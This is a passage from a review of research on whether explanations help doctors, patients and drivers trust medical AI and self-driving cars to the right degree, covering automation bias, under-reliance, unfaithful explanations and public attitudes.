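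In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, from the same year, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked intensive-care doctors to choose treatment doses for simulated patients. AI advice changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase its effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was did not predict how much the advice influenced their prescriptions.

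*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, tested a program that marked suspicious areas of a skin lesion and named the features that dermatologists look for. With these explanations, dermatologists trusted the program more and felt more confident than when they saw its predictions alone, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

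Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays in *Care to Explain?* (2024). One marked the area behind the AI's finding, and the other showed a similar X-ray from an earlier patient. When the AI was right, physicians were more accurate with the marked area than with the earlier X-ray. They also accepted advice faster with the marked area, whether or not the advice was right, so marking the area could be the more dangerous choice when the AI is wrong.

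Teaching clinicians about AI does not fully protect them from wrong advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, and those who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

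### Fluent reasons for a skin diagnosis

In the largest recent experiment, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI, and the AI was right on ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw one of three explanations: a heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

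AI advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if the explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it. Written explanations had an overall advantage because the AI gave five right answers for every wrong one. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would lose their advantage over a bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell to about 58%.

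A separate network made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to fit them, so its explanations could sound right without describing how the network worked. In one case the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. The mole was irregular, so a layperson had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited real criteria that the picture met only partly or unclearly.

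Lay participants also had trouble recognising a poor explanation. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it could help diagnosis. When the AI was right, written explanations had the greatest advantage over heat maps and similar images among explanations the dermatologists rated poorly. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

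The same project tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, choosing from hundreds of diseases. Without AI, their first answer was right in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their answers was right in 16.1%. AI advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, respectively. The physicians improved most when they saw the AI's prediction alone. Wrong advice did not mislead them the way it misled the lay participants.

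Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. Medical students who did the same task deferred more to wrong advice, according to Columbia DBMI. Xu's reasoning is that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for a less experienced person "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

The physicians' resilience to bad advice may partly reflect their starting accuracy of 11.5%, which left few correct answers for them to abandon. They also resisted good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but after seeing its answer the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only about a third. Their accuracy rose more when all three of their answers were counted, which suggests that many listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

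In both groups, people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own did worse when the AI was wrong than people who committed to an answer first. The experiment with photographs of meals also suggested that making people think before they see advice helps them when the advice is wrong.

### Rejecting good advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, found that rejecting correct AI advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did, although much of the concern about medical AI is that doctors will follow it blindly. The 125 participants were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans, reading every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with only an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on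 the scan. Participants often rejected correct advice when they were uncertain. The marks reduced this under-reliance and improved both performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in October 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the trial, reports that the group consisted of 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and that the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With that increase, a reader who was right on 80% of scans without help would be right on about 88%. The 1.84 figure combines the benefit of the advice with the benefit of the marks, because the comparison is with no AI. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

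Marks on a brain scan are relatively easy to check because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide whether it shows blood. This fits the earlier finding from mazes that explanations help when they make checking easier. Checking still took time, though. Readers were 1.81 seconds faster per scan with correct, marked advice than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The finding that under-reliance did more harm depends partly on how good the AI was. If an AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a reader has 40 chances to reject good advice and only ten to accept bad advice. If the reader rejects 15% of the good advice and accepts 40% of the bad, under-reliance causes six errors and over-reliance causes four, even though the reader is much worse at handling bad advice. With a less accurate AI, the same habits would make over-reliance the bigger problem.

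Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond brain scans. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini studied AI as a second opinion, given after the doctor has formed a view, in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals across six diagnostic settings. They attribute over-reliance to a tendency to defer to automation, and under-reliance to "self-anchoring", or clinicians sticking to their own first opinion. According to the summary by Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), clinicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and rejecting good advice did more harm.

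Making doctors give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice protects against bad advice because they have something to compare it with, but it also gives them an opinion to defend. Whether doctors should answer first depends on how often the AI is right and which mistakes hurt patients most.

In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though both were partly based on the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than one opinion. An explanation showing that the AI relied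 on the same shadow could in principle correct this mistake, but only if it is faithful to how the AI made its prediction.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians could also learn whether to trust an AI by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 people, recruited through an online survey platform, who said they were practising doctors. The AI labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug, without explaining why. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

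In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, and gave it 69.5 for patients with the label and 51 for those without it.

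In the second experiment, with another 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and they rated the drug 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
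| Treated, labelled barely sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, barely sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the AI's mistake in the first experiment. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 19 of the 30 in that group would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the other group. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have thought the labels were right. A doctor could discover the error only by comparing treated and untreated patients within each label. Treatment decisions can mislead people in real hospitals too, as they did when intensive care made asthma look protective against pneumonia.

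Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the invented disease and may have assumed that somebody had tested the AI. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments had no group with unlabelled patients or labels from a human expert, so they can't show that an AI's label is harder to unlearn than anyone else's. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how far they followed it.

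These results count against the idea that clinicians don't need explanations because experience will teach them when an AI is wrong. An individual doctor sees too few cases, and too selective a sample, to judge a system from memory. A hospital that records every recommendation, decision and outcome could make the comparison the doctors failed to make.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. An experiment that compares explained advice with no advice will usually favour explanations if the AI is good, because the advice itself helps. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues separated the two effects in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, and the AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it slightly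 more, but the difference could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with them. With only ten participants, the average could hide a real benefit for some and real harm to others.

How often the advice is right matters just as much. In the experiments with moles and brain scans, the AI was right about 80% of the time, so agreeing with it more often would by itself raise accuracy, as in the example of the 100 scans. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave some clinicians systematically biased advice, and agreeing with that more often does harm. Explanations that have the same effect on people can therefore look helpful in one kind of experiment and harmful in the other.

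The form of the explanation also matters, but its effect varies between studies. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with advice from a language model. Accuracy was 7.2% higher when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation, and 9.7% higher than when it listed possible diagnoses. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that physicians did best without any explanation. The results may differ because step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor several intermediate claims to check, whereas a paragraph justifying a skin diagnosis mostly repeats what the doctor can already see. The tasks and participants also differed, and the evidence for the 7.2% advantage is not very strong (P = 0.040).

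Expertise explains some of the differences, but not in a simple way. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on an earlier study suggesting that explained advice may be especially useful to non-radiologists who read X-rays, such as emergency doctors. In the brain-scan trial, less experienced readers also most clearly rated marked advice as more useful than bare advice. But being a doctor protects someone from a bad explanation only to the extent that they know enough about the case. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained in AI, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores.

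Researchers also measure different outcomes, which can affect whether explanations appear to help. In the experiment with dermatologists, explanations increased trust but did not improve accuracy. Agreement with the AI is also inadequate as the only measure. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found that clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time. Some would have reached the same answer alone, so the researchers developed separate measures of how far the AI had influenced each decision.

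### From written cases to hospital wards

Almost all of this evidence comes from invented or recorded cases. Participants had little else to do, could not harm anyone and knew that researchers were watching their decisions. Doctors on a ward face interruptions, tiredness and the possibility of a lawsuit. Fear of blame could make them follow the AI more or less often, depending on whether they worry more about being blamed for overruling it or for obeying it.

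Experiments also tend to include a far higher share of disease than doctors normally see. Half of the lesions that Xu and colleagues showed to the public were melanomas. If an AI classified 83% of melanomas and 83% of harmless moles correctly, about five of every six lesions it called melanoma in the experiment would be melanomas. But if only ten of 1,000 people who photograph a mole have melanoma, the same AI will correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 168 others. More than 95% of its warnings will be false, and each could come with a fluent explanation. Accepting the AI's advice more often, which raised accuracy in the experiment, would then send many healthy people to a doctor unnecessarily.

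Results can change when AI is used in a working hospital. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head scans at a single medical centre in 2021. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy in detecting bleeding and did not speed up their reports. This matters because explaining the AI's advice can help on the ward only if the advice itself does. The study did not test explanations, and its software may differ from the AI in the later trial, so it doesn't contradict the benefit of marks on a scan.

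An experiment lasting an hour or two also can't measure how years of using AI affect a doctor's skills. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, became worse at finding them unaided after using AI routinely. If that happens widely, doctors will gradually lose the knowledge they need to test an explanation, and the way today's experienced doctors respond to explanations may not reliably predict how their successors will.

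The missing evidence would come from trials in which hospitals randomly assign wards or doctors to receive AI advice with or without explanations and then follow the patients. Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend testing transparency measures this way, using outcomes such as how long a treatment keeps working. To tell whether the AI changed a decision, hospitals would need to record the doctor's opinion before showing the advice in at least some cases.

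### What patients want explained

Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals to find out what information people wanted about medical AI. The 31 people originally selected included clinicians, software developers, students, four patients, a family carer and a parent.

When participants sorted possible requirements by importance, 84% called it essential that people can ask for a human to review an automated decision. A smaller share, 68%, called it essential to explain the main factors behind a decision, the same share as for documenting the training data and for stating the AI's confidence.

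Participants also wanted more openness as the AI came closer to deciding someone's treatment. On a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum openness they would accept rose from about 6.5 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for an AI that recommends treatment. These ratings barely changed after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do.

The panel was a small group of volunteers, and only six of the original 31 joined as patients, carers or parents. Its results are better evidence of what a mixed group at one hospital considers reasonable than of what patients in general want. What participants said they would require may also differ from what they would insist on when ill and waiting for a result.

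Researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people answers to common medical questions without saying whether a doctor or an AI had written them. Digital Health Insights reports that participants found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when the guidance was incorrect. A patient who asks for an explanation may therefore prefer a clear but wrong answer to a hesitant but correct one. The lay participants who judged photographs of moles had a similar difficulty.

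### Telling patients that a doctor used AI

People may think less of a doctor who uses AI, even if they like an AI's answers when they don't know the source. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors, which were identical except that some mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Participants rated the doctors who used AI, even only for administrative work, as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

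These ratings were a response to the mention of AI, since the advertisements gave no evidence about how well it worked. They give doctors a reason not to tell patients about an AI tool, even if it improves their diagnoses. But patients can't contest what an AI did if they don't know it was used.

The Geneva workshops show how hard it is to settle on a form of disclosure. Participants' most frequent unprompted concerns included whether a hospital discloses its use of AI. Yet they rejected the organisers' proposal to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. They may have objected to that particular record rather than to disclosure itself.

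Patients who are told only that their doctor uses AI have to guess who made the decision. A radiologist could tell a patient, "I read your scan myself, and then a program checked it." This describes the human review that the Geneva participants valued most, and it might reduce trust in the doctor less than the advertisements did. Researchers could test this by giving patients both versions and asking how much they trust the doctor, and whether they understand who is responsible for the diagnosis and how to question it.

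## Do explanations help people trust a self-driving car to the right degree?

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car in 2024, while about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. Britons seem especially wary. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73% of them uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the study. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 85% would choose a human driver if price and convenience were the same.

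Americans are wary too. In a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, 24.7% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). Attitudes have changed little over a decade. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 63% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2017 and more than 70% in 2019 (Automotive Fleet, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). The share was 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025 (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). Only 13% of drivers in the 2025 survey would trust the car, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

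These polls can't show whether people trust self-driving cars too little, because the right amount of trust depends on how safe the cars are, and that varies between systems. Someone who refuses to ride in any of them may be right about one company's cars and wrong about another's.

People also judge a car differently depending on what they need from it. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* describes a 2026 survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Only 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents and only 12% rated Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers safe, a difference that could be due to chance. On safety from harassment and crime, 23% rated driverless cars safe, compared with 17% for cars with drivers. This gap came almost entirely from women. A woman who prefers a driverless car because she doesn't want to ride with a strange man may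 have a good reason, but it is unrelated to how the car drives.

### The reasons people give

People who distrust driverless cars mostly worry about how the cars will perform. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners in April 2026. Their top concern was personal safety (60%), followed by how the car would handle emergencies (58%) and difficult conditions such as bad weather (51%).

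The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked drivers about several levels of automation for *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay in control at all times. At Level 5, the car drives itself anywhere. The table gives the share of drivers who were very or extremely concerned about each problem in 2025.

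| Concern | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Relying too much on the technology | 44.0% | Not asked |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% |
| Distraction | 30.1% | Not asked |
| Confusion about how to use it | 24.9% | Not asked |

Lack of explanation is missing from the table because the foundation asked drivers to rate a fixed list of concerns that didn't include it. The survey therefore can't show whether drivers would like the car to explain itself. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* reports a British survey in which opponents' main concerns included accidents, technical failures, the lack of human control, hacking and liability. Lack of explanation wasn't among the concerns reported there either. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons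 fear job losses most, a concern unrelated to how the car behaves.

In these sources, mostly researchers and industry analysts call for explanations. A JD Power director said consumers need to see that the cars "clearly communicate what they are doing", but that was her interpretation, not an answer from the survey. Survey respondents did ask for control. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this.

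Explanations could still ease some of the concerns in the table. A passenger who worries about malfunctions might relax if the car's display shows that it has detected a cyclist. But knowing what a self-driving car is gives people little reason to think it drives well, and this general knowledge doesn't seem to have made them more confident. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, while JD Power's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100.

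### Drivers who trust too much

Unlike a nervous passenger, a driver who supervises a Level 2 system tends to trust it too much. The system works so often that the driver stops watching and isn't ready when it fails. The names of these systems may encourage this. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. The same survey found a big increase in fear of fully self-driving cars, so a population can trust one kind of automation too much while fearing another.

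Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case. In April 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, closed a nearly three-year investigation in which it reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes to which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently contributed. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it, and that its name could lead people to overestimate its abilities.

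The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion about a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla steered out of its lane and hit a barrier, killing the driver. He had probably been playing a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The board blamed his over-reliance on Autopilot and the car's poor monitoring of his attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger alerts through a software update, and NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update was enough.

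Explanations on a screen would do little for a driver who is looking at a phone. Drivers have to notice an explanation before it can correct their trust, and those who trust the car too much are the least likely to be paying attention. A steady stream of correct explanations might even make the problem worse. A driver who has heard a sensible reason for each of 1,000 manoeuvres will see little point in checking the next one, even though it may go wrong. Such drivers need a car that monitors where they are looking, and they need to be told clearly, before they set off, what the system can't do.

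### Telling drivers what or why

Explanations can still help drivers who are paying attention. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing.

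Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. They could feel the braking anyway, so the message used up their attention without telling them what to look for. Drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, and they drove better with that message. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience.

Giving the reason probably worked because it also warned the driver. "Obstacle ahead" directs drivers' eyes to the road, where they can check for the obstacle, so it helps whether or not they trust the car more. But drivers did not like the safest messages best, so a company that chose messages by drivers' preferences would pass over them. The designs that made people think before seeing an AI's advice about meals were also less popular.

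More information isn't always better. One study in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) used a full-motion simulator to test an AI coach that taught people to drive a racing car. Instructions on what to do and explanations of why each helped people learn, but too much information at once could overwhelm them. Someone supervising a self-driving car in heavy traffic has even less attention to spare than a learner on an empty track.

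### Telling passengers before or after

A robotaxi passenger can't act on an explanation the way a supervising driver can, but explanations can still make the ride more comfortable. A record of them may also help later if the passenger complains or someone is hurt.

If the aim is to make passengers comfortable, the timing of an explanation matters. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simulated car that did all the driving. Its 32 participants rode with no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and the chance to approve or reject the action after hearing the reason. People trusted and liked the car more when it explained an action beforehand rather than afterwards. The timing made no clear difference to their anxiety or mental effort.

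Explanations given in advance raised trust most in the simulator, but a car can't give them in the most frightening moments of a real ride. It can easily announce a planned lane change, but it has no time to announce that it will brake for a child who has just run into the road. Passengers are most likely to want a reason when the car brakes like this. The blind passengers whom Ma and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to ask, after the car braked hard, what had happened.

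An advance explanation can also raise passengers' trust in a car without helping them judge whether the car deserves it. An experiment can only show whether explanations help passengers tell a good car from a bad one if it includes a car that drives badly.

### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, did something close to the reverse. They kept the driving good and made the explanations bad. Their 232 participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds in which the car always drove correctly and lawfully, while a voice and a dashboard display explained what it was doing. Each person saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another car cutting in, and saw each one three times with different explanations:

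- An accurate explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- The right action with a wrong reason, for example a cyclist crossing instead of a pedestrian.
- A wrong action and a wrong reason, for example that the car was merging right because of a cyclist when it was really slowing down for a pedestrian.

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rather rely on it or take control. The researchers converted the second answer to a ten-point scale, and the table shows it converted back to a percentage.

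| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People noticed the errors easily, unlike the lay participants who judged explanations of moles. Most people can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but few know whether a mole's outline is a sign of cancer. Ordinary people can therefore check explanations more easily in driving than in medicine, as long as they are watching the road.

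Some of the false messages described actions that would have made the car crash, while others described actions that would only have sent it the wrong way. Confidence in the car's driving was about 0.45 points lower for the dangerous errors.

Participants were also less willing to rely on the car in situations they rated as more dangerous, but more willing in ones they rated as more difficult, even though the two ratings usually went together. People may accept that a computer handles a difficult manoeuvre better than they do, yet want to be in charge when someone could get hurt. The owners in JD Power's survey made a similar distinction: 54% had high trust in a self-driving car to collect food, and 31% had high trust in one to transport children. It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence when more is at stake, even if the car drives equally well in both cases.

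### Are riders wrong to lose confidence?

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the car's driving fell even though the driving was identical. On one view, participants made a mistake by letting an irrelevant fault in the commentary affect their answer. The question was about driving ability, and they had just watched the car drive well.

But the commentary is irrelevant only if it comes from a separate program unconnected to the driving. If it reports what the driving software detected, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist has a fault in its perception. Such a fault can kill, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. Someone who watched a few seconds of that drive before the crash would have seen nothing wrong with the steering.

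A wrong explanation should lower a passenger's trust in a car's driving only if cars that drive badly also explain themselves wrongly more often. As a rough illustration, suppose a passenger thinks that 80 of 100 cars drive well and 20 drive badly. Poor perception causes both bad driving and wrong explanations, so the good cars give a wrong explanation on 5% of trips and the bad ones on 40%. If each car makes one trip, 4 good cars and 8 bad ones would give a wrong explanation. A passenger who hears one should therefore lower their estimate that the car is good from 80% to 33%. If separate software writes the explanations and makes errors on 10% of trips however well the car drives, 8 good cars and 2 bad ones would give a wrong explanation, and the estimate should stay at 80%.

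In the first case, a correct explanation would raise the estimate only to 86%, because even bad cars usually give correct explanations. So passengers who lose a lot of confidence after an error and gain little from a correct explanation may be reasoning well. The good driving they have just seen is also weak evidence, because even a bad car drives correctly for most 20-second stretches.

The second drop, from 3.68 to 2.84, is harder to defend. When the message describes a merge but the car brakes in its lane, the passenger can see that the message didn't control the car, which suggests a fault in the commentary rather than the driving. The false message might still be a sign of careless engineering, and a passenger might wonder what else the company failed to test. But it is odd that people lost more confidence when the false message described a dangerous manoeuvre that the car wasn't making.

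Whether riders are right to judge a car's driving by its explanations depends on whether the stated reasons influence the driving, which riders can't observe. Some driving models write reasons that only weakly influence the car's path, so passengers would learn less about the driving from those explanations, whether right or wrong. A company can't consistently tell passengers that accurate explanations show how well the car understands the road but that wrong ones are only errors in the text.

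Companies can also easily avoid the penalty by making the messages vaguer. "Slowing for traffic ahead" is wrong less often than "Slowing because the cyclist ahead is turning left". Vaguer messages would protect passengers' confidence, but they would also hide the perception errors that should lower it.

### What simulators and videos leave out

The experiment shows that wrong explanations lower trust compared with accurate ones. It doesn't show that accurate explanations raise trust compared with none, because the car always gave explanations. If accurate explanations don't raise trust, a company that adds explanations risks getting some wrong without gaining any trust. The car also never drove badly, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell good driving from bad.

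Participants may have guessed what the researchers were interested in, because they saw the same drive three times with only the message changed. Their average age was 23.6, nearly three-quarters were women, and many may have been students earning course credit. The situations came from a list of common causes of crashes and included flat tyres, skidding on a wet road and objects falling from other vehicles. Most taxi rides include none of these, so passengers might soon tire of messages that seemed useful during repeated emergencies.

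Above all, people watching a video have nothing at stake. A simulator feels more like driving than a video does, but everyone in it still knows that a crash won't hurt them. One question also fitted robotaxis poorly because it asked whether people would rather take control themselves, which a supervising driver can do but a passenger in the back seat can't.

### What robotaxi riders report

Few people have the experience that would answer these objections. By February 2026, 5% of US adults said they had ridden in a driverless car (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Batur and Pendyala put the share at about 7%. In their survey, nearly 72% of past riders would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of other respondents.

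Batur and Pendyala say that experience "strongly shapes attitudes", but people who already trusted self-driving cars were more likely to ride in one. By their own figures, about four-fifths of the people who feel comfortable with the cars have never ridden in one, since only 7% of adults have ridden and 72% of those are comfortable.

In another survey, JD Power asked robotaxi riders directly how the ride had changed their trust. 47% said they gained trust, 51% said their trust was already high and stayed high, and 2% said they lost trust. This is better evidence that riding itself affects trust, although the riders were keen on new technology and had to remember how they felt beforehand.

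However, an uneventful ride is a weak reason to trust a self-driving car more. One serious crash in every 10,000 trips would be a terrible record for a company's cars, but the other 9,999 trips would end without one, and most passengers would probably leave reassured too. A passenger can judge whether the car brakes smoothly and stops in the right place, but not how often it fails to detect a child at night.

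JD Power's figures also don't separate the effect of explanations from that of the ride. Waymo's interface already communicates with passengers, so they experience the driving and the explanations together. The company could separate the two effects by randomly assigning cars a detailed or a plain display, then comparing how often passengers contact support, ask the car to stop early or book again. That would show whether explanations make people more willing to ride. To find out whether they trust the car to the right degree, researchers would also need to see whether passengers with the detailed display notice when a software update makes the car worse. They could compare versions that differ in minor faults, such as needless braking, since it would be unethical to put a dangerous car on the road for this test.

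## Can a system earn trust without explaining itself?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for over half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accept such drugs because trials and experience show that they help. Defenders of opaque AI argue that people likewise have good reason to rely on a system if careful tests show that it works, even if nobody can explain its outputs. This would be extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's behaviour.

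Medical history also shows that a convincing explanation can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Surgeons had harmed patients by following reasoning they understood well.

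Defenders of opaque AI argue that the pneumonia models in the asthma case predicted deaths correctly, and that the mistake would have been to use them for deciding whom to send home, which nobody had tested. Regulators approve drugs for particular uses, and hospitals could likewise restrict each AI to the tasks it has passed tests for. That rule is sensible, but a trial that sent pneumonia patients home on a model's advice would have revealed the fault by endangering people with asthma, whereas researchers found it without putting anyone at risk by reading the model.

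### Reliability as a reason to believe

The best-known philosophical defence of opaque medical AI comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program usually calculates the right dose of chemotherapy, for example, a doctor can believe its next answer without being able to follow the calculation. They call this view computational reliabilism and accept four kinds of evidence for it:

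- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check that a result isn't an artefact of how they built the model.
- **Track record:** they look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box from outside doesn't solve the problem of trust. A heat map comes from a second program that the doctor can't follow either, so she needs a reason to trust that one as well. In the tests, some heat maps barely depended on the model, which supports this argument. The argument is much weaker against readable models, which need no second program to explain them.

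Their formal definition amounts to

Pr(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > Pr(next results are trustworthy | earlier successes were luck).

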